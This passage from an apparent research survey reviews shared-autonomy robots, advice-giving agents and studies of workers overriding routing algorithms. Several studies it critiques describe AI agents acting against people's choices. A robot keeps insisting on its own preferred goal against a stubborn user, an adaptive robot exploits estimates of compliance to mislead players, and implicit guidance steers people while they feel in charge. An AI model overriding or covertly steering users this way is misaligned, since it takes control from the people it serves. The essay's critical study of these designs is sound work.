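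At the start of a movement, a single perfect step has no excess cost, so the formula makes β infinite. Zurek and colleagues prevent this by adding a constant to the excess. If the constant is 2, one perfect step gives a β of 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 and leaves the user in full control. After ten perfect steps, β is 7.5 and the user's share is 0.13.

If β is low for every listed goal, the robot asks the user to demonstrate the new task a few times. It uses these demonstrations to learn a cost function that favours similar movements, and adds this function to the list. The check has the same purpose as Milli and colleagues' trial period for missing features, but it continues as long as the arm is in use.

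### CASA in simulation

Zurek and colleagues tested the method on a simulated seven-joint arm that people moved by pressing keys. The robot's list contained two targets. Users reached for one of them in the first task, reached for an unlisted target in the second, and poured out a cup at an unlisted place in the third.

The researchers first recorded expert movements. When the arm followed the best path to the unlisted target, the robot's belief in one of the listed targets soon rose to almost 1. A system that divides control according to belief would have left the user with no control. CASA's β stayed low for both listed targets, so the user kept full control.

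The researchers also compared CASA with a blending method that gives the robot more control as the arm gets closer to the most likely target. The route to the unlisted target passed near a listed one, so this method took over and pulled the arm towards the wrong place.

In the user study, 11 people did the same tasks with CASA, with the blending method and with no assistance. Before each task, they saw an example of the movement they were meant to make. The researchers measured effort by counting key presses and calculated how far each movement strayed from the example.

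With the listed target, CASA reduced effort and error compared with no assistance, and did about as well as blending. On the unlisted tasks, before any demonstrations, it led to less effort (p = 0.0005) and less error (p = 0.005) than blending, and was practically the same as no assistance. After five demonstrations of each task, people needed fewer key presses with CASA than without help. Their movements also became more efficient when pouring, but not when reaching for the new target.

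The efficiency measure was misleading in the pouring task. The researchers scored efficiency by adding up the squared speed of the arm, which favored smooth, slow movements. The blending method scored better than the others even though it forced people to the wrong target, where they could not pour. The arm moved smoothly because the users had little influence on it. A false correction also improved the score in the kitchen game.

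Participants rated every method low on the unlisted tasks, except for CASA after the demonstrations. Returning control prevented a false correction, but users did not feel that the robot had understood or helped them. All but one of the participants were men, all were aged 20 to 30, and most had a technical background, so probably few had the difficulties that assistive arms are meant to help with.

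### Clumsiness or a new goal

A low β shows that the user's movements fit none of the listed goals well. The user may want something else, or may be struggling to reach a listed object. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish an extremely erratic user from one with a new goal. At an excess cost of 30, either user gets full control. The user with a new goal needs it, but the struggling user loses help when it would be most useful.

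This matters because motor impairments make people who use these arms more likely to give accidental commands, as *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (2020) points out. The paper recommends that robots infer which command a person intended instead of assuming it was the one they gave.

A low β is much stronger evidence of an unlisted goal for some users than for others, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose every user has an unlisted goal 20% of the time, and an unlisted goal produces a low β in 95% of cases. Suppose also that a listed goal produces a low β 5% of the time for a user with steady hands, but 60% of the time for a user with a severe tremor.

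| User | Low β, listed goal | Low β, unlisted goal | P(unlisted goal) when β is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady hands | 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 | 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 | 83% |
| Severe tremor | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 | 28% |

The same reading probably means that the first user has a new goal but that the second needs help. A designer who tests the cut-off only on people with steady hands will choose one that doesn't work for people with tremors.

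The opposite rule, which gives more help to anyone who strays from the expected path, would suit the user with a tremor but bring back the deadlock at the drawer. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes the general trade-off, in which too little assistance leaves the user with a heavy workload and too much can weaken their sense of control.

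The direction of the errors may help tell the two users apart. Ten commands that alternately veer left and right average out to straight ahead, while ten that all veer left suggest a target on the left. CASA's β combines all the errors into one total, so it does not use this difference directly. Direction is not conclusive, though, because a user with a false belief about the controls may also veer left every time. Reddy and colleagues tried to learn such beliefs from known tasks.

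### Learning from a user's habits

Jonnavittula and colleagues' method, SARI, needs no list of goals. It relies on people repeating everyday tasks, such as opening the same fridge. One neural network summarises the user's current movements, and a second predicts the next movement from what this user did on similar occasions. A third estimates whether the current movements resemble any recorded earlier, and the robot takes less control when they don't.

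Jonnavittula and colleagues also calculated how far such a robot can lead someone astray. Suppose it is convinced that the user wants a familiar object, but the user wants a new one 10 cm away. Each pushes towards their own target, and pushes harder the further away it is. If the robot has a 0.6 share of control, the arm settles where the two pushes balance, 6 cm from the user's target:

distance from the user's target = robot's share × distance between the targets

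If the third network works well, the robot takes less control the further the new target is from the familiar one, because the movements look less alike. The error is therefore greatest when the two targets are close together. For example, an arm that has learned to fetch a fork is most likely to misdirect someone reaching for the spoon beside it.

To test SARI with erratic users, the researchers added random noise to a simulated person's commands. SARI still reduced the person's effort on a familiar drawer task at every noise level tested, and reaching for an unfamiliar cup took no more effort than with direct control. This is encouraging for people with tremors, but because random noise has no consistent direction, the test does not show how well SARI would work for someone who always drifts to one side.

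In a study with 10 non-disabled people, Jonnavittula and colleagues compared SARI with CASA and with direct control. The tasks were dropping a lemon into a pan, pouring soup into the pan and stirring it. The researchers limited the robot's share of control to 0.6 so the user could always influence the arm. When people did tasks the robot had not learned, CASA's average share was close to this limit. It misidentified the new tasks as familiar ones and made them take longer. SARI took much less control on the new tasks, and nine of the ten participants preferred it.

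This contradicts the original study, in which CASA recognised unlisted tasks. The robot already knew the lemon task, and the two new tasks, pouring and stirring, involved carrying something to the same pan, so the movements may have been too similar for CASA to tell apart. Jonnavittula and colleagues also built their own version of CASA with a different learning procedure, which may have worked less well.

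They then ran an hour-long pilot with one disabled person who uses robot arms every day. This person operated the arm remotely and completed the lemon and soup tasks, which the robot already knew. SARI and CASA each reduced the time the person spent giving commands, and SARI opposed those commands less often. The pilot did not include a new task, so it does not show whether either method can tell a disabled user's difficulties from a new goal.

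SARI avoids treating unfamiliar goals as errors, but it also has no standard for judging the habits it learns. If someone regularly picks up a glass with an unstable grip, the robot will learn that grip and repeat it.

### Steering a user towards a different goal

The robots described so far try to serve whatever goal the person has. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) built a robot that sometimes tries to change the person's goal. They point out that users can be wrong, for example by choosing a grip that will drop the object or by stacking a heavy item on a fragile one.

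The robot ranks the goals in advance and estimates how adaptable the person is, meaning how likely they are to switch when they see the robot heading for a different goal. If the person seems adaptable, the robot keeps heading for the goal it ranks highest. If they insist on their own choice, the robot switches to that goal.

A robot that cared only about reaching the best goal would never give way, because only its own movements affect the arm. Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore subtract points for disagreement. In their experiment, the best goal was worth 11 points and the other 10, and the robot lost 0.32 points for each step of open disagreement.

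Suppose the person will never switch, and reaching the better goal gains 1 point. Insisting loses 1.28 points if four steps of disagreement remain, so the robot should give way, but only 0.96 if three remain, so it should carry on against the person's wishes. In the simulations, the robot likewise sometimes reached its preferred goal even with a completely stubborn user, because it was already close by the time it recognised the stubbornness. The penalty is the same whether the person has a strong reason for their choice or hardly cares.

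The researchers tested the robot with 51 people who used a joystick to clear two bottles from a table. They asked each person which bottle they wanted to take first, then programmed the robot to rank the other one higher. Each person did the task three times.

| Robot | People | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Always heads for the other bottle | 18 | It always reached the other bottle |
| Insists or gives way, depending on the person | 16 | 9 people took the other bottle in the last trial, and 12 did so at least once |
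| Follows the person | 17 | 15 people took the bottle they had chosen in every trial |

People trusted the second robot more than the first. They rated their trust in it at 3.94 out of 5 on average, which was not significantly different from the rating for the robot that followed them. With so few people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Nikolaidis and colleagues count the nine switches as better team performance, but nobody can say whether they were improvements by the participants' own objectives. The bottles stood symmetrically on the table, and the second was better only in the robot's program. The ranking represented a reason such as one bottle being too heavy to lift safely, but the participants had no such reason to switch. The researchers had told them only that the robot "has a mind of its own". The experiment shows that many people will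 give way to an insistent robot and still trust it, and this would be true even if the robot's ranking were wrong.

Estimating a person's adaptability doesn't solve this problem, because it measures how readily they yield, not whether they were mistaken. Similarly, when a partner gives way at a blocked tomato crate, that doesn't show that they were mistaken.

### Goal lists that change during the task

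If the main fault is that the robot's list of goals leaves out what the person wants, a longer list might help. *Casper* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses a model trained on images and text to propose goals based on what the robot's camera sees. For instance, if someone is moving a jar of pasta towards a laptop and a cooking pot, the model can infer that they probably want to pour the pasta into the pot, even if the laptop is closer.

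Casper runs the same query on the model several times while the user steers the arm. If enough answers agree, the robot announces its guess, and the user presses a key to accept or reject it. The robot takes over only if the user accepts. In a study with 13 able-bodied people and three household tasks, users succeeded in 88.9% of attempts with Casper, compared with 76.4% under direct control with no help. Their success rates were lower still with two older methods of inferring goals, at 40.3% and 45.0%. *From Perception to Assistance* (2026) leaves more of the initiative to the user, who starts the automatic grasp by raising two fingers and then closing a fist.

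In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the program updates its list of possible goals throughout the task. A language model receives a description of the scene and what the user has done so far, then proposes many goals. Once someone has opened the oven, for example, it might propose putting food inside. The program keeps collecting proposals until at most one in twenty names a goal that has come up only once, then discards those goals.

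This keeps the list short, but it also removes unusual goals, which a robot is most likely to take for mistakes. Fu and colleagues use two safeguards. First, the robot compares the user's movement with the one that would serve each listed goal. If the two differ by more than 90 degrees for every goal, the robot leaves the user in full control, and the language model can use this in its next proposals. Second, the robot helps only when it is more than 80% sure of a goal, and even then takes only a 0.1 share of control.

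The first safeguard misses many cases, because an unlisted object often lies in roughly the same direction as a listed one. The second limits the harm in those cases. In the earlier example with targets 10 cm apart, a robot with a 0.1 share of control would push the arm 1 cm off target, compared with 6 cm for a 0.6 share.

In a study with 12 people, this method had about the same success rate and completion time as direct control, but people spent less time operating the joystick. Eleven preferred it to the alternatives, and the other preferred direct control. On tasks for which the robot had no prepared skills, everyone succeeded by the third attempt. Casper did worse here than in its own study, and participants complained that it "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". As with CASA and SARI, each method did best in the study its own designers ran, so the comparisons between methods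 are less convincing than those with direct control.

### Showing the user what the robot has inferred

A user can correct a robot's wrong guess about their goal sooner if they can see the guess. In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024) used a screen to show the probability the robot assigned to each goal. In studies with 25 people online and 10 in a laboratory, people were more willing to let go of the controls when they could see that the robot had identified their goal, and they stepped in when it was wrong.

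Hoegerman and colleagues then changed how the robot interprets commands. If the screen shows that the robot already favours the fork, a user who wants the fork has little reason to push hard, so the robot treats a strong push as evidence against the fork. Suppose the robot gives the fork a probability of 90% and the spoon 10%, and they lie in almost the same direction. With β = 2, one full-strength push that way lowers the fork's probability to about 65%. Under the ordinary method, the push would barely change the probabilities. In a further study with 12 people, users needed fewer commands with the new rule than with the screen alone.

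The rule depends on people watching the screen and responding to it. When they let go, the robot gradually takes more control, so a user who lets go because their hand is tired may appear to approve of a wrong guess.

The arm's movement can also reveal the robot's guess. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, give the example of a tissue and a cup that lie in nearly the same direction. The shortest path to the tissue would look the same as a path to the cup, so the user couldn't tell whether to let go. Their robot chooses movements that make progress and are much more typical of someone who wants the tissue than of someone who wants the cup. It usually does this by swinging a little to one side.

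They first tested this on a screen with 20 people, pausing each trial halfway to ask whether the robot had understood. With ordinary assistance, people said yes in 38% of trials and correctly identified the robot's guess in 54%, close to chance with two targets. With the more revealing movements, both figures rose to between 96% and 99%. Some people found the strongest version too assertive.

In a second test, 15 people used a real robot arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 cm apart. The revealing movements reduced participants' control effort by 27% and lengthened the task by 12%, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds.

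Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident about the wrong goal. The user would probably notice the error sooner, but might find it harder to resist the robot. In their system, the user's share of control can fall to 0.2 when the robot is certain of the goal and close to it. At that share, the arm would keep moving towards the wrong object at 60% of its top speed until the robot revised its guess, even if the user pushed at full speed in the opposite direction.

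## Studies in which the partner can refuse advice or set the agent's behaviour

A partner can ignore advice they disagree with, whereas a user who disagrees with a robot arm has to push against it. The refusal also gives the agent some evidence about the partner, although people refuse advice for very different reasons.

### What a refusal could mean

Suppose the agent in the tomato kitchen says onion soup earns twice as much per minute, and the partner takes another tomato. The table lists five possible reasons for the partner's choice and a way to look for each.

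| Reason for refusing | What the agent could try | Result that would support this reason |
|---|---|---|
| Another goal, such as practising the recipe | Offer to help with the tomato soup | The partner accepts |
| Distrust of the agent | Suggest using one of two identical plates | The partner ignores this too |
| Misunderstanding | Put the advice in other words | The partner switches to onions |
| Knowledge the agent lacks | Inspect the onions | They are spoiled |
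| Too much effort to judge the advice | Suggest a single onion soup as a trial | The partner tries it |

These tests can mislead. A partner who wrongly believes that tomato soup earns 60 points would also accept help with it.

The agent could ask for a reason, but people don't always have one ready. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) examines the reasons people wrote for accepting or rejecting an AI's writing suggestions. Some people rejected a suggestion because they had found a logical flaw or thought it did not fit their argument. Others gave no specific reason for rejecting a suggestion, and some gave none for accepting one.

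An agent can learn more from a refusal if the partner understood the advice. *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* (2022) found that people avoided more of a faulty adviser's bad suggestions when the adviser explained the intermediate goal behind each one. A partner who refuses after such an explanation is less likely to have misunderstood the advice.

Distrust is hard to separate from a difference in values. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), a person and a robot searched a town for threats while the robot estimated the person's priorities and modelled their trust. Adopting the person's priorities raised trust when the robot started without a good estimate of them, but made no apparent difference when it started with one. In the simulations of *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*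 (2024), even a robot with different values could earn high trust if the task carried little risk. A partner who readily accepts advice may therefore still have different goals from the agent's.

### When the person and the robot can both be wrong

*Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) uses a game in which refusing the robot is sometimes the right choice. A person steers the robot across a frozen lake of 8 by 8 squares. Stepping on a slippery square loses 10 points and sends the robot back to the start. The person identifies these squares with 90% accuracy on clear ice but only 40% in fog, while the robot's accuracy is 75% everywhere. The person can also give up 2 points to use a sensor that is always right.

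The robot sees each move before carrying it out. The first experiment compared five styles: no help, interrupting the move, interrupting with an explanation, taking control, and taking control with an explanation. The researchers recruited 30 people, who each played two rounds with every style, and analysed the results of 29. Scores were higher with every kind of intervention than with no help, and highest when the robot took control. Explanations made no significant difference to the score. Most people nevertheless liked interruption with an explanation best and taking control without one least.

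The researchers then built a robot that estimates how likely its current partner is to comply. It starts by treating every compliance rate as equally likely and updates this belief by Bayes' rule after each response. In its simplest form, the estimate is

(1 + number of times the person complied) ÷ (2 + number of interventions)

If someone complies three times out of four, the estimate is 4 ÷ 6, or 67%. The robot simulates how the game might continue with such a person and uses the results to decide whether to interrupt, take control or do nothing.

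The second experiment recruited 28 new people and analysed data from 25. Each played two rounds with the helpful adaptive robot, two with a robot that followed a fixed rule, and two with a hostile adaptive robot that tried to lower the score. The helpful robot scored highest, and 17 of the 25 people liked it best. Five preferred the fixed-rule robot and three did not answer. The hostile robot used the same method of estimating compliance and pushed the average score below zero, so an agent can use an estimate of how readily someone complies to mislead them as well as to help them.

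In both the 2024 paper and an earlier workshop paper, *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality* by Natarajan, Xue and Gombolay (2023), the robot estimates only people's willingness to comply, although the workshop paper says that the robot also infers their preferences. The 2024 model also assumes that the person and the robot know the same reward, and the researchers told everyone to take the shortest path. The robot therefore cannot learn from a refusal that its partner has another goal.

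The estimate also combines different kinds of refusal. Natarajan and colleagues count a person as opposing the robot when that person repeats the move it stopped or uses the sensor. But people who repeat the move may be sure they know better, while those who use the sensor may only be unsure whom to believe.

The robot could learn more by considering where the refusal happens. Suppose the person sees a square as safe and the robot sees it as slippery. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand and the two make errors independently, the chance that the person is right on clear ice is

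(0.9 × 0.25) ÷ (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75) = 75%

In fog, the same calculation gives 18%. On this evidence, the robot should usually give way on clear ice and insist in fog, but both refusals count the same in a single compliance rate.

### Why the best advice can leave someone worse off

Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, write that a person may refuse advice because of mistrust, misunderstanding, preference or incapability. They show that advice can do harm if the adviser ignores what the person will do after refusing.

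In their example, a person at a fork can go left and earn 0.5 points, or go right and reach a second fork, where going right earns 1 point and going left loses 1. The best plan is to go right twice. An inexperienced person would choose at random at the second fork and earn 0 on average, so without advice this person goes left at the first fork and earns 0.5.

Now an adviser recommends going right both times. The person follows each recommendation with probability α and otherwise does what they would have done alone. With probability 1 − α, they ignore the first recommendation and earn 0.5. With probability α, they reach the second fork, where they earn 1 if they follow the advice again and 0 on average if they don't. Their average result is

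(1 − α) ÷ 2 + α²

| Chance of following each recommendation | Average result with the advice | Average result alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

If α is above 0 but below one half, the person does worse with the advice than without it. The first recommendation leads them to a fork where they need the second, which they will probably ignore. A better adviser would tell this person to go left at the start. Advice can also make someone do worse on a single decision. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) gives the example of a person who is right 60% of the time alone and has an aid that is right 70% of the time. Accepting the aid's advice half the time lowers this person's accuracy to 55%.

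Dieckow and Murena's method estimates both how often a person accepts advice and how they act otherwise, which is called their fallback policy. The probability of an action is

P(action) = α × (1 if the agent suggested it, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × P(action under the fallback policy)

Two invented partners show why the agent needs both estimates.

| Partner | Follows advice | Otherwise | Takes an onion when advised to | Takes a tomato when advised to |
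|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | Always takes tomatoes | 80% | 100% |
| Ben | 20% | Takes onions 75% of the time | 80% | 40% |

If the agent recommends only onions, it cannot distinguish Ana from Ben. Occasionally recommending tomatoes would show that Ana usually follows advice and that Ben mostly ignores it. The method can therefore distinguish a partner who is generally unwilling to follow advice from one who has a reason to refuse particular suggestions. It cannot determine whether Ana takes tomatoes because she likes them or because she has misread the price.

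Dieckow and Murena tested the method on simulated users crossing a grid towards a target, with landmarks that attracted or repelled them. When users accepted at most 30% of suggestions, the method scored higher than an adviser that always recommended the best route, and about as high as an adviser that knew the user's behaviour from the start. In a separate test, advice was least effective when the adviser greatly overestimated how often the user would accept it. When acceptance declined over time and the adviser could stay silent, it saved its suggestions for critical moments.

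The score in these simulations counts only reaching the target in few steps, so a user's attraction to a landmark is treated as an obstacle. The adviser allows for the attraction because the user might refuse to go elsewhere. As α approaches 1 and users follow advice more faithfully, the advice approaches the highest-scoring route and takes less account of their preferences.

The acceptance rate can also fall for reasons unrelated to trust. In the simulations of *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), acceptance rose over the first five interactions as the adviser learned the user's goals and biases, then fell after about ten. The error in the inferred goals had stopped changing by then, so acceptance probably fell because few suggestions worth accepting remained.

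### Proposals that take effort to judge

A programmer may reject a large rewrite of their code because checking it would take too long, even if it would be an improvement. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model this reason for refusing separately from a lack of interest in the result. In one version of their model, the chance of acceptance is

P(accept) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−κ × (gain − ρ × distance²)))

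The gain is how much the person would value the change, and the distance is how far the change is from what they have now. The number ρ measures how hard the person finds it to judge distant changes, and κ measures how consistently they respond to the balance of gain and effort. The table uses κ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, with a gain equal to the distance. Its last column gives the Fisher information about ρ, which measures how much the person's answer helps the agent estimate ρ.

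| Distance | Chance of acceptance | Information about ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 18% | 12.1 |
| 4 | 2% | 4.5 |

Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the agent always learns most from a proposal that the person is more likely to reject than accept. It learns little from a small change because the effort of judging it hardly affects the answer, and little from a very large one because the person will almost certainly refuse.

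One study used only simulated users to test a planner that looks two proposals ahead and considers what each possible answer would reveal. When proposals were hard to judge, users reached their preferred goal in 51.5% of runs with this planner, compared with 21.5% with one that also learned about the user but looked only one proposal ahead. The planner had no advantage when proposals were easy to judge. The model does not include distrust or private knowledge, so it would treat refusals for those reasons as signs of low value or high effort.

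### Letting the partner set the agent's behaviour

A partner who can adjust the agent has less need to refuse its help. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) trained an agent for the kitchen game with additional rewards for putting onions in pots, plating soup and delivering it. During training, they set each reward at random, sometimes below zero, and gave the agent these values. The agent learned to play differently for different values, so a person can later change its behaviour by changing them.

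In a first experiment, 59 people played with this agent at its neutral settings, without seeing the controls. In four of five kitchens, they scored higher with it than with an agent trained only with copies of itself, and most preferred it.

The main experiment had 116 participants, who earned a bonus for every soup. Each person used two of the five kitchens and played three rounds in each kitchen with each of three versions of the agent. With the controllable version, participants could encourage or discourage putting onions in pots and delivering dishes, or leave either setting at neutral. The fixed version had random settings that they could see but not change, and the hidden version had random settings that they could not see. Participants then chose a partner for a tenth round.

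After each round, people rated the agent on a 21-point scale. The table shows how much higher they rated the other two versions than the hidden one, after adjusting for the score.

| Version | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | +1.76 | +0.39 | +0.18 |
| Controllable | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |

Seeing the agent's settings made it more predictable, but people found it clearly more effective and enjoyable only when they could choose the settings. When the settings were fixed, the gains in effectiveness and enjoyment were small enough to be due to chance. Control raised the enjoyment rating slightly more than one extra soup per round did, which raised it by 1.23. In every kitchen, people were most likely to choose the controllable version for the final round. People rated an agent lower when they thought it had not followed its settings, especially if they had chosen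 the settings themselves.

In three kitchens, people tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez see this as some evidence that people give up points for a more predictable partner. But the two controls allow nine combinations, and nobody could try more than three in a kitchen before the final round, so some people may not have known which combination scored best. Showing them the average score for each combination before they chose would help separate this lack of knowledge from a preference.

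The controls also specify only what the agent should do. A person who discourages the agent from delivering soup may want to deliver it themselves, or may think the agent does it badly. The settings do not record the reason, and the person cannot use them to tell the agent about a side goal.

### Feeling in charge while following the agent

In their maze game, Nakahashi and Yamada compared a supportive agent with one that pointed out the best target (explicit guidance) and one that guided people to it through its own movements (implicit guidance). Each person did five tasks with each agent. In three of the tasks, the two targets were in winding passages of similar length. In the other two tasks, one target was in a shorter passage but might escape.

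After five tasks with an agent, people answered questions on a seven-point scale, including whether they felt they had the initiative. The F statistic in the table compares the differences between the three agents to random variation, and is usually close to 1 if the agents do not really differ.

| Measure | F | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Caught the best target | 79.9 | Both guidance agents did better than the supportive agent |
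| Felt they had the initiative | 36.4 | Higher with implicit than with explicit guidance |
| Found the agent easy to work with | 29.8 | Explicit guidance did worse |
| Could easily find the agent's target | 1.8 | No significant difference |

Nakahashi and Yamada report that the two guidance agents did not differ significantly in how often they led people to the best target. People felt more in charge under implicit guidance, which is an advantage if the agent's target is the right one. But if a person had a good reason to want the other target, that feeling might make them less likely to notice that the agent was steering them.

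The agents also differ in what they can learn from a refusal. The explicit guidance agent starts with a probability of 1 that the person is heading for the best target. Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero, so this agent learns nothing when the person heads for the other target. The implicit guidance agent starts with equal probabilities for both targets and updates them as the person moves. It can infer which target the person wants, but not why. Nakahashi and Yamada acknowledge that their model assumes people regard the agent as rational, and that in reality people may not trust it.

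### Keeping a record of goals

None of these agents lets a partner state a goal of their own. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues at Microsoft, November 2026) proposes that AI systems for office work keep an explicit record of people's goals. Each entry records what the person wants to achieve, who is responsible, who else is involved, and when and where the work happens. It also records why the person wants the result and how they plan to reach it, which links each goal to larger and smaller ones. The paper reports no test of the proposal.

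The record also shows whether a person stated a goal or a system inferred it. Molinaro and colleagues warn that a goal inferred from behaviour should not automatically be treated the same as one the person has endorsed. They want systems to present inferred goals as candidates that people can edit or reject. In the kitchen, an agent that has watched its partner fetch tomatoes could enter "likes making tomato soup" and label it as a guess. Without the label, another agent might later take the entry for something the partner had said.

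Partners can endorse a goal that is based on an error. For example, a partner who has misread the price might sincerely endorse "make tomato soup". If they wrote "to earn the most points" in the "why" field, the agent can see that the plan does not serve that purpose and tell them the true price. If they wrote "to practise the recipe", the agent has no mistake to correct. Like the price list, the "why" field helps to separate a false belief from a different goal, but it relies on the partner's own account.

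People cannot always give a full account of their goals, because some are unclear even to them and others emerge only during the work. Molinaro and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Bond and colleagues in which people often left out objectives they later recognised as important. People also cannot identify a belief as false while they still hold it. An agent can suggest goals they may have forgotten, but Molinaro and colleagues point out that its evidence is mostly about past actions, while goals concern the future.

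People may also have good reasons to keep a goal private. Molinaro and colleagues warn that an employer could use these records for excessive monitoring, and say that not every manager, colleague or AI system should see every goal. A worker who avoids the heavy onion crate because of a sore wrist may not want the injury on record. If the agent stops steering only when it gets a reason, the worker must either disclose the injury or lift the crate.

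## Records of people overriding algorithms at work and in products

Employers who use algorithms to plan work often record what their workers then do. Researchers have used these records to study drivers who leave the recommended route, packers who choose a different box, merchants who overrule a stocking decision and doctors who dismiss a warning. In all these jobs the software only advises, so it can't stop anyone as a kitchen agent can by blocking a tomato crate. The records show how often people depart from advice they are free to ignore, but not how they would react to a teammate that resists them.

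### Delivery drivers who leave the route

Route-planning software usually looks for the order of stops with the shortest total time or distance (the travelling salesman problem). In a 2018 project at MIT, Li and Phillips compared one year of planned and actual routes at a large soft-drink company. Drivers changed the order of stops on 75% of the 55,525 routes. The table shows the extra distance on the changed routes, measured in straight lines between stops.

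| | Mexico | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Routes | 7,644 | 47,881 |
| Routes with a changed order | 45.8% | 79.8% |
| Extra distance on those routes | 12.1% | 1.7% |

American drivers changed the order far more often, but their changes added much less distance. The share of departures is therefore a poor guide to the harm they do. The 75% may also be too high, because Li and Phillips removed warehouses and months with no recorded departures, assuming data-entry errors.

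Li and Phillips conclude that crews' departures from their planned routes add no economic value, but distance alone can't establish this. A crew that drives 2% further to reach a shop while its owner is there may save a second trip, and the study's measure would count only the extra distance.

Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025), in *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, studied 54,390 parcel routes in Shanghai, each with 3 to 19 stops. They did not know what guidance the couriers had, so they calculated the fastest order themselves, using travel times that a program predicted from past deliveries. Couriers went somewhere other than the best next stop 53% of the time. The median route was predicted to take 54% longer than the fastest order, and only 6.2% of routes matched or beat it.

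When two stops were otherwise equally attractive, the couriers were 1.65 times as likely to pick the one on the fastest route. That advantage disappeared once the stop was about 37% further away than the alternative, in both distance and time. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul interpret this as a preference for quick wins. If they are right, the couriers were planning short-sightedly, like a partner who fetches the nearer tomatoes and overlooks the cooking time.

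They also checked whether the couriers were avoiding traffic that the program did not know about. If so, the routes predicted to be slowest should have taken less time than predicted, but the researchers found no such relationship. This makes it less likely that the couriers were using knowledge of traffic, but it does not rule out knowledge of the customers or packages, which the data did not cover. A courier might visit an office only when someone is there to receive the parcel. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul cite an estimate that 10 to 15% of packages need a second delivery, but they compare only travel times, so a detour that prevents a failed delivery counts only as added travel time.

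The 54% figure probably overstates the loss even in travel time. A program that searches a huge number of possible orders of stops for the lowest predicted time will tend to pick routes whose times it has underestimated. The couriers' own routes took a median of 51% longer than predicted, so the routes predicted to be fastest might have overrun too.

Couriers with at most 11 days of work typically chose routes about as well as more experienced couriers. The median chosen route was 55% longer than the fastest one for the newcomers and 54% longer for the rest. The averages differed more, at 125% and 83%, mostly because of a small number of very slow routes.

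As a remedy, Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul suggest showing couriers only two or three possible next stops, though they say this should be tested experimentally first. Hiding the other stops would limit couriers' choices rather than advise them, with the same risk as the curator that hides the bakery route from drivers who want to stop there. A courier who knows that an office closes at noon could not choose it if the screen did not show it.

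Some hidden aims don't deserve protection, though. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul also cite research on drivers who recorded failed deliveries at addresses they had never tried. Drivers were more likely to do this when the customer was unlikely to complain. They may have been acting correctly by their own objectives, but the customers did not get their parcels.

### What Amazon hoped to learn from its drivers

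Amazon and MIT viewed departures more favourably. In 2021 they ran a competition to predict the order in which experienced Amazon drivers visited their stops. Of the 229 teams that entered, 48 qualified for the final. *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022) quotes the organisers' hope that understanding why drivers leave the computed route would lead to safer and more efficient routes and more satisfied drivers.

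The winners describe their method in *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (Cook, Held and Helsgaun, 2021). They had data on 6,112 routes from 17 American depots, with an average of 148 stops per route. They calculated the fastest possible order of stops for the 1,107 routes that Amazon had rated as high quality and on which the driver had delivered every package.

| Route | Average travel time |
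|---|---|
| Fastest order | 181 minutes |
| Fastest order that finishes each zone before starting the next | 187 minutes |
| Order the driver took | 204 minutes |

The drivers' routes were 12.9% longer than the fastest ones. Most drivers finished the stops in one small zone before moving to the next, and this habit accounts for about a quarter of the difference. Promised delivery times explain almost none of the difference. The drivers missed 647 promised times across 163,177 stops, and computed routes that ignored those times missed 667 to 695.

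The remaining difference may reflect what drivers know. Amazon's list includes where to park, which roads are hard to navigate and which stops a driver can conveniently serve together. None of these is in the data, so Cook and colleagues could not check how much each mattered.

The drivers may not have chosen the extra 23 minutes. Amazon gives its drivers a computed route, which they adjust as they go, but it did not release those routes to the teams. Cook and colleagues think the overall shape of a route probably comes from Amazon's software and the smaller adjustments from the driver. Finishing one zone at a time might therefore be part of the computed route. Without the computed routes, outsiders cannot count how often drivers departed from them. Outsiders also cannot tell what the high rating means, because Amazon did not disclose its reasons for giving it.

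Researchers still use these data to learn rules that predict drivers' routes, as in *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models of expert decision making* (2026). Such rules can help a company plan routes that drivers will follow. But a rule can be equally accurate whether drivers group their stops to save on parking or only out of habit, so Christiano's problem arises here too.

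### Packers who choose another box

The driver studies compare a real route with one that nobody drove. In a randomised experiment, researchers can compare what actually happens under two arrangements.

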